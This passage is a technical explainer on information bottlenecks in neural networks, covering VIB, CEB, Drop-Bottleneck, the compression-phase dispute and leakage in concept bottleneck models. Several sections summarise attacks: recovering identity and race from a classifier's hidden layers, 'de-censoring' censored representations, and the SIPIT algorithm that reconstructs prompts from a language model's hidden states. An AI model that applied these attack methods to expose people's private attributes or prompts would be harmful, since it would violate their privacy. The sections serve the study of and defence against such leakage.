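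Robustness is only indirect evidence about leakage, because a message could contain the candidate's name and still produce marks that are hard to manipulate.

### Penalising only what the label does not explain

In the one-number example, the message carries nothing except the mark, yet VIB's penalty is 1.18 bits. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed penalising I(X;Z|Y) instead, which is what the message reveals about the submission to someone who already knows the mark. Since the message depends on the mark only through the submission,

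I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

Substituting this into the usual objective gives

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) = (1−β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y).

For β below 1, the two methods therefore have the same ideal solution if the weight on I(X;Z|Y), relative to the task term, is β/(1−β). They differ in the bound that the network trains on.

The conditional entropy bottleneck, or CEB, learns a separate reference q(z|y) for each label and penalises the average of log₂ [p(z|x)/q(z|y)]. The label is needed only to compute this penalty during training, and the encoder never receives it. In the example, the references can be centred at +1 and −1 with σ = 0.5, where they match the messages exactly, and the penalty drops from 1.18 bits to zero, which is the correct value. With the examiner who slips 10% of the time, the correct value for a message that sends all of A is 0.469 bits, which is the information it carries about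 the slips.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, describe a simple way to build a bottleneck. They add standard normal noise to the output of a network's second-to-last layer and learn one centre per class. The average penalty, in nats, is then half the squared distance between the layer's output for an input and the centre of that input's class.

Fischer compared the methods on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, using 60 networks with the same architecture. CEB was more accurate than VIB at every penalty weight, while their measured rates were nearly identical. With equal weight on I(X;Z|Y) and the task term, both had measured rates of about 3.3 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten equally common classes. But these measurements were lower bounds, so the true rates could have been higher.

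Another experiment replaced the labels with random ones, so the networks could only memorise which label went with each image. Ordinary networks always did so eventually, but CEB and VIB networks did so within 100 passes through the data only at the weakest penalties.

CEB's penalty doesn't count information that the label itself reveals. If marks are correlated with schools, the message can reveal as much about the school as the marks do without being penalized. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for using both penalties together. It constructs encoders that have the same total rate but different amounts of information beyond the label group. A penalty on that extra information alone doesn't limit how much the message reveals about the group.

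### Dropping features instead of blurring them

Drop-Bottleneck, the method of Kim and colleagues, removes whole features. A feature extractor turns the input into d numbers, and the bottleneck replaces number i by zero with probability pᵢ, which training adjusts. The numbers that survive pass through unblurred, apart from a common scaling factor. The penalty is

Σ H(Xᵢ)(1 − pᵢ),

where Xᵢ is now the i-th feature. A feature with 4 bits of entropy and a 75% chance of being dropped adds 1 bit. The sum overstates the rate when features repeat each other. For two identical 4-bit features, each dropped half the time, it gives 4 bits, but at least one copy survives in three cases out of four, so the true rate is 3 bits.

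Each feature is either dropped or kept, so training can't directly compute how a small change in pᵢ affects the prediction. The method uses a smooth approximation instead. After training, a user can remove the randomness by keeping every feature with pᵢ below 0.5 and deleting the rest.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this preserves the compression. In their images, a handwritten MNIST digit partly covered a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes of objects. They trained a feature extractor with a bottleneck to classify the photograph, with the digit as the nuisance. Then they froze the extractor and trained a new classifier, the probe, to read the digit from the message.

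With the noise on, VIB and Drop-Bottleneck gave similar results. As β rose to about 0.1/d, the probe's error rose to around 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, while the error on the photographs barely changed. Higher values of β also worsened performance on the photographs. The probe was a simple logistic classifier, so its failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

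Switching off the noise affected the two methods differently. For Drop-Bottleneck, the probe's errors stayed close to those with noise, especially at high β. For VIB, replacing each random message with its mean made the digit much easier to read. The photograph errors started rising before the digit had become unreadable. VIB's noise had hidden much of the digit, but the means still contained it.

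The table of penalties shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder sends a mean of +0.1 for one school and −0.1 for the other, with σ = 1. The penalty is 0.007 bits, and one noisy message gives almost no information about the school. Without the noise, the sign of the message always identifies the school. Removing the noise at test time is not unusual, and Fischer and Alemi did it to get stable predictions. The bound on the rate in training does not apply to a system that runs without noise. The bound also covers only one message at a time, so a receiver that gets many noisy messages about the same submission can average the noise away.

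### Which parts can fail

The bound on the rate holds for any weights, even those of an untrained network, provided that the noise stays on and the average covers the inputs the system will actually meet. In practice, people estimate that average from a sample. If the true average penalty is 10 bits, a message can't carry more than 10 bits on average about any unwanted variable, however badly training went. (How far designers can rely on low measured rates is a separate question.)

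Drop-Bottleneck's penalty is a less reliable bound on the rate. Kim and colleagues estimated each feature's entropy by sorting its values into 32 bins, so the estimate can never exceed 5 bits. But a feature that isn't dropped passes through at full precision and could hold far more. The formula is a valid bound if the features take only 32 values, but otherwise it can understate the rate.

The prediction bound also holds for any weights, but it can only show that information is present. If the receiver predicts well, the message must contain information about the mark, but bad predictions could mean either that the message lacks the information or that the receiver is poor at reading it.

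The bounds do not guarantee that training finds the best message for its rate, or that the message keeps the right bits. Both depend on the optimiser. Korshunova and colleagues showed this with a tiny problem that has two input numbers. The sign of the first number always gives the label, and the sign of the second agrees with the label 90% of the time. The message therefore needs only one bit, the sign of the first number. VIB still made some use of the second number, and an attacker could fool it by shifting that number by 1. Korshunova and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including the training procedure and the approximate objective, but couldn't say which was responsible.

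Training can also collapse. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalty weights, and every run with a weight above about 0.37 on I(X;Z|Y) ended at chance accuracy. In theory, this shouldn't happen when each image has only one correct label, because a message that gives exactly the label is then the best solution at any weight. They attributed the collapse to the networks' limited capacity and reported that only larger networks could train under stronger penalties.

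Tavakoli and Bose avoided part of the problem by training in stages. They trained a feature extractor without any penalty, froze it, and then trained a small noisy compressor and a receiver for each of eight penalty weights. Accuracy averaged 65.6% across four image datasets, compared with 57.3% for VIB networks trained end to end. Most of the difference came at strong compression, where the VIB networks collapsed, so training, rather than the limit on information, caused at least some of their loss in accuracy.

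## Do networks discard irrelevant information without being told to?

Ordinary training doesn't penalize the rate, but Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training still makes networks discard most of the information their task doesn't need. If that were generally true, designers could use a hidden layer of any well-trained network as an information bottleneck.

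Their evidence came from very small networks. The input was 12 yes-or-no values, which allow 4,096 patterns, and the label was a yes-or-no property of the pattern. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and each neuron applied tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks from different random weights. They treated each layer's output as a message Z, sorted every neuron's output into 30 equal bins, and used the bins to calculate I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y). They then plotted one against the other in what they called the information plane.

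During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of passes, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second period the compression phase and attributed it to the randomness of training, which estimates the gradient from a different batch of examples at each step. Once the error is small, the gradient's average is tiny compared with its variation between batches, so the weights drift almost at random. The researchers argued that this drift erases details of the input that do not affect the error.

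When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the late compression phase also removed information about the label. The paper notes that its findings still needed checking on larger problems. On MNIST, it examined only the gradients, not the information in the layers.

### The counter-experiments

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with the activation function ReLU in place of tanh. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers on both the original task and MNIST. A network with no activation function generalised well while its estimated information about the input kept rising.

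They also removed the randomness by computing each gradient from the full training set. The tanh networks still compressed and the ReLU networks still didn't, so compression can't require random drift.

The argument became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which reviews the controversy, quotes a reply on the reviewing site OpenReview claiming that Saxe's group "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The estimates did have a problem, but it affected both sides.

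### Why a narrow layer is not a limit in bits

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the true mutual information in the tanh networks could not have changed during training. These networks add no noise, and tanh never gives two different numbers the same output, so for all but a vanishingly small set of weights, each of the 4,096 inputs produces its own pattern of outputs in a layer. This pattern identifies the input exactly, so I(X;Z) stays at 12 bits.

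If the input X is continuous, the mutual information between X and Z is infinite, because each further decimal place of Z can add about 3.3 bits of information about X, and an exact real number has infinitely many decimal places.

Making the layer narrower does not force it to discard information. One neuron that adds up 12 yes-or-no inputs with weights 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on stores all of them in the digits of a single number. Random weights produce a code that is harder to read, but they still give each combination of inputs its own number with probability one. ReLU can merge different combinations, because it sends all negative sums to zero.

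What the bins had recorded was clustering. Goldfeld's group illustrated this with one tanh neuron that had to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. Its output is roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and training makes the weight w grow. If the four inputs are equally common, 30 bins give these estimates:

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | True I(X;Z) | Estimate from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
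| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | three values within 0.00001 of −1, and 0.998 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |

At the larger weight, three of the outputs fall into the same bin, so the estimate drops. But the outputs are different, so a receiver that reads them exactly can still identify the input.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the output would make the loss real, because no receiver could then tell those three inputs apart. The true information would also be about 0.81 bits. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the neuron with this noise, the information dropped in two steps as the inputs merged.

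They then added noise to every hidden neuron in a version of the 2017 network. The network's information about the input rose and later fell, and it fell when the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together. Constraining the weights to keep neurons away from the extremes of tanh removed almost all the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the network that did compress, test loss worsened late in training. These results make it doubtful that compression causes good generalisation.

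Goldfeld and colleagues trained a more realistic network, a convolutional network on MNIST, and recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative. In the layers they plotted, those signs distinguished almost all of 10,000 images at every stage of training. Telling 10,000 images apart takes 13.3 bits, so these layers kept far more information than the 3.3 bits needed for the digit label.

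### Where the dispute stands

Few recent accounts claim that compression happens in every network. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that compression depends strongly on the activation function and the estimator. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier analyses as unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It avoids the infinities by studying networks whose neurons can output only two values, and concludes that compression doesn't necessarily indicate better generalisation.

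Results can still depend on the choice of estimator. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports different results for ResNets, a common type of image network, under binning and under a method that smooths the data with small kernels. With the smoothing method, the ResNets showed no interpretable bottleneck pattern.

Other researchers still report or assume two phases. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares them with grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after fitting its training data. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a larger image network. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea of lossy compression to the training of language models, which the original dispute did not cover.

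Accounts of the geometry agree more. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) explains the late phase by the shrinking variation among the network's representations of inputs from the same class, which is close to Goldfeld's account. This kind of compression helps a designer restrict a component only if noise then hides the small differences that remain within each class.

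### What a gender classifier knows about faces

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested whether an attacker can recover such leftover information from networks trained on ordinary tasks. For each of seven datasets, they trained one network on a task and a second, the attacker's, to predict a different attribute from the first network's last hidden layer. The attacker could run the first network on its own labelled examples, half as many as in the training set.

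The attributes were only weakly associated with the tasks. In the six datasets where the association was measured, it was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

They also tried two ways of "censoring" the message, which means training the encoder to hide the attribute. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the attribute, and the encoder's loss falls when those predictions are poor. The second method, an information penalty, adds a penalty on information about the attribute to VIB's penalty on the rate.

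Each cell below gives the task accuracy, then the attacker's accuracy on the attribute, in percent. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

| Data: task → attribute | Guessing | Uncensored | Adversarial | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records: mortality risk → age band | 66.3 / 16.0 | 84.3 / 32.5 | 80.2 / 32.0 | 82.6 / 26.6 |
| UTKFace: gender → race | 52.3 / 42.5 | 90.4 / 62.2 | 90.2 / 53.3 | 88.2 / 53.3 |
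| FaceScrub: gender → identity | 53.5 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 33.7 | 97.9 / 30.2 | 97.7 / 10.6 |
| Places365: indoor or outdoor → type of scene | 56.2 / 1.4 | 91.4 / 31.0 | 90.8 / 12.6 | 89.8 / 2.3 |
| Twitter: age → author | 45.2 / 6.9 | 76.2 / 38.5 | 58.0 / 34.3 | not tested |
| Yelp: review score → author | 42.6 / 15.9 | 57.8 / 33.1 | 56.8 / 27.3 | not tested |
| PIPA: identity → whether two faces share a photo | 7.7 / 68.5 | 77.3 / 88.0 | 52.0 / 70.0 | 29.6 / 82.0 |

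Without censoring, the attacker did better than guessing on every dataset. The FaceScrub network only had to classify faces as one of two genders, yet the attacker could use 64 numbers from its last hidden layer to identify the right person out of 500 about a third of the time.

Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. Their comparison with guessing doesn't show that training created the features, because an untrained network may also pass on much of its input. But the origin of the features doesn't matter to someone trying to keep identity from a receiver.

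Adversarial training often gave little protection. On the Twitter data, it lowered task accuracy by 18 points and the attacker's success by only 4. An earlier study had reported much better protection, but it tested the censored messages with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary used in training. Song and Shmatikov gave their attacker the same architecture as that adversary.

They also built a stronger attack, which they call de-censoring. The attacker trains its own uncensored network and learns a transformation that turns censored messages into approximations of that network's messages. On FaceScrub, this raised the attacker's accuracy against adversarial training from 30% to 40%, above the 34% from the uncensored network.

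Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress what a network has overlearned is too strong for some of their own results. On Places365, the information penalty reduced the attacker's accuracy from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% from guessing, and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. De-censoring raised the attacker's accuracy to only 3.1%. They attribute this resistance partly to the penalty on the rate. Increasing that penalty reduced leakage, but it could also stop a network from learning its task.

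The result for attributes missing from the training data is harder to counter. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then used the messages to predict race on test images of four races. The predictions were right 61% to 62% of the time, almost the same as when the training set included all the races. Designers can't censor an attribute in this way if their training data contain no examples of it. A penalty on the rate needs no such examples, but Song and Shmatikov did not test one on the missing races.

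As for the cause, Song and Shmatikov found that the lower layers of a gender classifier resemble those of a network trained to recognise race or identity, and that the resemblance appears early in training. They also compared gender classifiers trained on equal numbers of images of 50 people and of 500. Training on 500 people moved the network further from its random starting point. They conjecture that varied data push networks towards general features, which also serve other tasks.

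### How much text fits in one vector?

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so real layers have finite capacity. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can hold at most d × b bits. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens chosen freely from its vocabulary.

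Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this space a language model can decode. They froze the model, placed one adjustable vector before a text and optimised the vector until the model could predict the text from it. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct preceding tokens at each step.

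With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of book text. The result was the same for fan fiction published after the models' release, so the model was not just recalling text from its training. For random words, which the model can't predict from context, the limit was 792 tokens.

The difference between the two limits mostly reflects how predictable the text is. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from book text and 4,500 from random words. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it removed about 2,100 bits from book text, or 6.5% of the theoretical maximum. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens in the 1B model.

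The experiment shows that sending only one vector is a very weak restriction if training rewards the encoder for using the space. It doesn't show that ordinary training fills a layer with hidden text, because these vectors came from a separate, compute-heavy optimisation for each text. According to Kuratov and colleagues, trained encoders rarely compress more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

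### Do language models lose anything from a prompt?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that the usual type of language model almost surely keeps everything. "Injective" means that no two inputs give the same output. Their theorem concerns the model's final hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the next one. With probability one, two different prompts produce different last-token states, if the following conditions hold:

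- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for tanh but not for ReLU.
- The vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

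The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero, so random initial weights have no chance of producing a collision. They then show that gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any.

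An engineer can still cause a collision deliberately by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that the model can't tell them apart. The theorem also treats states as exact real numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the final state of Llama-3.2-1B has at most 2^32,768 possible values, fewer than the number of possible 2,000-token prompts, so some of those prompts must produce the same final state.

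Such collisions seem to be very rare among real texts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer, a thousand times their threshold for a collision, and 0.62 in the last layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions.

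They also recovered prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT. The attacker needs the model and one layer's hidden states at every position of the prompt. SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and does the same for the next position. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also worked on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, where it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

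With access to the state at every position, SIPIT needs at most 320,000 trials for a ten-token prompt on Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Someone with only the last state would face about 10^45 possible prompts in a brute-force search. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

### Recoverable is not the same as used

Suppose the examination board gives its marking model the last hidden state of a language model that has read the whole submission. If the theorem applies, changing the candidate's name almost surely changes that state, even if the mark stays the same. Swapping names and comparing the marks therefore tests only whether the marking model uses the name.

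*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models aren't invertible in the strict mathematical sense and treats a model as invertible if someone can find an inverse in practice. By this standard, SIPIT shows that language models are invertible for a receiver that gets the states at every position. Whether they are invertible from a single state remains open.

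A model that can decode a message may still be unable to use it for anything else. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that a model can recite a text from a vector optimised to reproduce it, but can't use the vector for other tasks as it would use the text itself.

However, unused information can become useful after a little retraining. Song and Shmatikov retrained networks from the original tasks to predict the hidden attributes, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training set. With 4%, a former gender classifier recognised individuals 15 percentage points more accurately than a network trained from scratch on the same data. The gains were smaller on most other datasets, and in three of five trials on the health records, retraining was slightly worse than training from scratch.

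Censoring the last layers of the gender classifier did not prevent this, because someone with the whole network can build on an earlier layer, which a receiver that gets only the message can't do. Censoring the early layers blocked the retraining but also made the network worse at recognising gender. At the strongest setting, censoring the first layer lowered accuracy by 45 points, to no better than guessing.

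## Does labelling the bottleneck keep other information out?

A designer can assign a meaning to every number in the message, which nobody did for the hidden layers in Song and Shmatikov's tests. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to do this. One layer of a network is resized to have one unit for each concept on a human-named list, and an added loss trains each unit to predict its concept. The rest of the network, the receiver, gets only these predictions.

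For the examination board, the concepts might be "names the right cause" and "gives a date". The marking model would receive only the encoder's confidence in each, as a number between 0 and 1. The message looks like a short form that a human examiner could have filled in.

Koh and colleagues tested three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the receiver learns the task from the true concept labels. In use, the receiver gets the encoder's predictions instead.
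- **Sequential:** the encoder learns the concepts first, and the receiver then learns the task from the finished encoder's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, with a loss equal to the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

One of their datasets has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The joint model named the wrong species for 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent one and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. All three concept models got only 3% to 4% of the attributes wrong. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the concept models graded arthritis at least as well as the ordinary network.

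The design also lets people intervene. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur can correct the model's number for bone spurs, and the prediction changes accordingly. Interventions also test for leakage. If the receiver depends on information besides the concepts, replacing the encoder's predictions with the true labels removes that information, and accuracy falls.

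### A label sets a minimum, not a maximum

The concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but does very little to keep out other information. Suppose that 91% of a group of submissions name the right cause, whichever of two schools they come from, and the encoder can't distinguish them from the rest. The concept loss is then lowest if the encoder outputs 0.91 for every submission in the group. If it outputs 0.90 for one school and 0.92 for the other, the average concept loss rises by only 0.0009 bits, but the unit carries a full bit of information about the school if the two schools are equally common.

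Joint training rewards the encoder for doing this whenever the extra bit improves task performance, especially when λ is small, as in the joint bird model above (λ = 0.01). *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't distinguish cats from dogs. A joint encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs. The receiver can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two numbers.

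*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that jointly trained models learned information about the target beyond the concepts, and concluded that "there is no concept bottleneck" in them. It argued that independent and sequential training give the encoder no incentive to learn this extra information, because neither trains the encoder on the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training partly because it mitigates this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead changes the loss so that each unit's value must also be predictable from its concept, which is a form of compression penalty.

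### Leakage that nothing rewards

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that an encoder can leak information even if it has never seen the task. They trained an encoder with two units, "is 4" and "is 5", on MNIST digits with every 4 and 5 removed. The correct answer for both units was therefore always "no", and the concept labels carried zero bits. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict from the two units' confidences whether a digit was odd or even. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a network given only the true concept labels could reach at most 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%, which means that the two confidences carried at least 0.11 bits about parity.

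This happens because a classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Digits on the same side of the boundary get the same answer but different confidences, which reveal something about where each digit lies. Here the two confidences roughly tracked each image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. A network given only that position could predict parity with 86% accuracy.

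Concepts can carry other information even when they have no meaning. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by which side of a random flat boundary in the space of pixel values an image fell on. As they added concepts, the accuracy of parity predictions made from the confidences approached the 99% that a network reached with all 784 pixels. Each confidence gives the input's distance from one boundary, and enough distances from different boundaries determine its position.

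They also built a small artificial task with two input numbers and three mutually exclusive concepts. These are the accuracies of networks with different information:

| What the network receives | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Sequential encoder's outputs, squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Sequential encoder's outputs, unrestricted | 95.9% |
| The two original inputs | 99.3% |

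The encoder with unrestricted outputs identified the right concept only 87% of the time, yet its outputs were almost as useful as the inputs. The middle rows differ because of the function applied to the outputs, which most designers would choose without thinking about privacy. Sequential training therefore removes the training pressure on the encoder to leak information, but some information still leaks because the outputs are confidences.

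### What happens when a concept is missing

Joint training leaks much more when the named concepts are not enough for the task. In a third experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers for each case and computed seven input features from them. The task was to predict whether at least two of the three numbers were positive. The model had only two labelled units, for the signs of the first two numbers.

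They measured success with the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on the two true signs reached 0.875, the best possible with that information, because the signs differ in half the cases and only the third number then determines the answer. The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy above 90%, while the two true signs allow an accuracy of at most 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put this ceiling at about 83%, which looks like a mistake.) Each of the two units on its own predicted the missing third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, although the first two numbers contain no information about it.

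Across repeated runs, the labelled units still leaked the third sign, with AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69, even when the model had a spare unlabelled unit meant to capture it. The spare unit did not reliably learn that sign.

Another remedy is to make the units uncorrelated. Concept whitening does this during training and aligns chosen outputs with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 is below 4. The trained model passed the method's own purity checks. But a separate probe could predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3 with over 95% accuracy from any single output, even one aligned with a different digit.

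There are two reasons for this. First, each output in a whitened image network is a grid of numbers, but the purity checks use only a single summary of that grid. Second, zero correlation doesn't imply independence. If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², their correlation is zero, even though a completely determines b.

### Sending only yes or no

The exact confidence values carry the extra information, so an obvious fix is to send only 0 or 1 for each concept. Havasi and colleagues call this a hard concept model and say that it avoids leakage. They train the receiver on the true labels, so it cannot learn a private code. When the model is used, they randomly draw 0s and 1s according to the encoder's probabilities and average the receiver's predictions over 200 draws.

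Their results on the bird photographs show how little the concepts can matter in a joint model. In this table, a concept prediction counts as right only if all 112 attributes are right:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, confidences | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
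| Hard, each concept predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never predicted all of a bird's attributes correctly but still identified most of the birds. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the hard models improved, but the joint and sequential models often did worse because the replacement removed the extra information in their confidences.

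The last row shows their main proposal for making hard models accurate. Ordinary encoders predict each concept separately, so they can't express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Predicting the concepts in sequence lets the encoder express this. The bird photographs are a favourable case, though. The annotators' labels were noisy, so researchers gave all photographs of a species the same labels, based on the most common attributes for that species. A network can therefore recognise the species first and then output its attributes.

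Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that hard concepts solve the problem. In their experiment with random cuts, the yes-or-no labels alone also predicted parity more accurately as the number of concepts grew, though never as well as the confidences did. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. The concept labels themselves contained the information about parity, so a model that sends only the labels adds nothing to them. But a designer who wanted to keep parity from the receiver would still have failed.

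The hard design reliably limits only the amount of information that gets through, and its 112 yes-or-no answers can carry at most 112 bits. Naming one of 200 equally common species takes only about 7.6 bits, which leaves room for other information. The encoder's mistakes can also carry information if the attributes it gets wrong depend on, for example, the background of the photograph.

If the concepts are insufficient for the task, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no units that the encoder can use freely. They also define a completeness score, I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), where C stands for the true concepts. It equals 1 when the concepts contain all the information the input has about the task. A low score means the concept list needs additions. The side channel makes the model easier to understand because the extra information no longer distorts the concepts, but that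 information still reaches the receiver. In the bird experiments, the side channel had 100 units, so it could carry up to 100 bits. Designers can switch it off at prediction time by having a small network predict its values from the concepts, but this lowers accuracy.

### Measuring leakage in a concept model

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show that high concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. They trained two joint models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the task with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model's task accuracy stayed at 100%, while the second's fell to about 33%.

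They propose a score for each concept that compares the unit's value ĉᵢ with the true label cᵢ:

leakage about the task = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;Y) − I(cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

Suppose the task variable has 1 bit of entropy. If the true label carries 0.3 bits about it and the unit carries 0.5 bits, the score is 0.2. A second score measures, in the same way, the extra information each unit carries about the other concepts. Across six synthetic datasets, the correlation between the first score and the accuracy lost under intervention ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. An older measure, which trains small networks as probes, gave clearly positive values even for hard models, where the score should be zero.

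Parisini and colleagues used the scores to compare possible causes of leakage. A low λ caused leakage, as did a format that could carry more information than the concepts need, such as unrestricted scores for yes-or-no concepts. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a receiver too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine, because the encoder then performed part of the receiver's computation and passed on the result. Raising λ reduced leakage, but it levelled off above zero, and above about λ = 10 the models often failed to learn the task.

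Some newer models represent each concept by a vector. Parisini and colleagues studied one such design, concept embedding models, with 16 numbers per concept, and found leakage at every setting. Stronger concept supervision increased how much each vector revealed about the other concepts. This is unsurprising, since training only requires that the vector predict its own concept.

The scores work well for their original purpose, testing whether a concept-based explanation is faithful, but less well for checking a restriction on information. A unit that revealed the candidate's handwriting would score zero if the handwriting were unrelated to the mark and to the other concepts. The scores can also miss information encoded across several units, because they assess units one at a time or in pairs.

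When λ was set high, hard models were about as accurate as models that send confidences in most of the experiments. Sending confidences clearly helped only when the receiver was too simple for the task. A designer with a complete set of concepts and a capable receiver may therefore lose little accuracy by sending only yes or no.

### Concepts that work even when the words are random

Recent systems often work without concept labels. They use CLIP, a network that turns both images and phrases into vectors, and measure how close an image's vector is to each concept phrase's vector. A final layer predicts the class from these measurements.

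Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, replaced the concepts in such a model with random phrases from a dictionary. With 60 random phrases, the model classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 90.9% when it used about the same number of phrases suggested for the task by a language model. The measurement for each phrase is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the image's vector, so 60 measurements preserve much of the vector whatever the phrases mean. Even with meaningful phrases, the model's explanations could be strange. In one case, the concepts it used to recognise a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

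Their alternative arranges the decision as a tree. The first node separates animals from vehicles, later nodes separate smaller groups, and each node has its own short list of concepts. The average number of concepts that contribute to a class fell from 57 to 7. Accuracy was 91.6% with meaningful concepts and 76.5% with random phrases, so the tree depends more on what the phrases mean.

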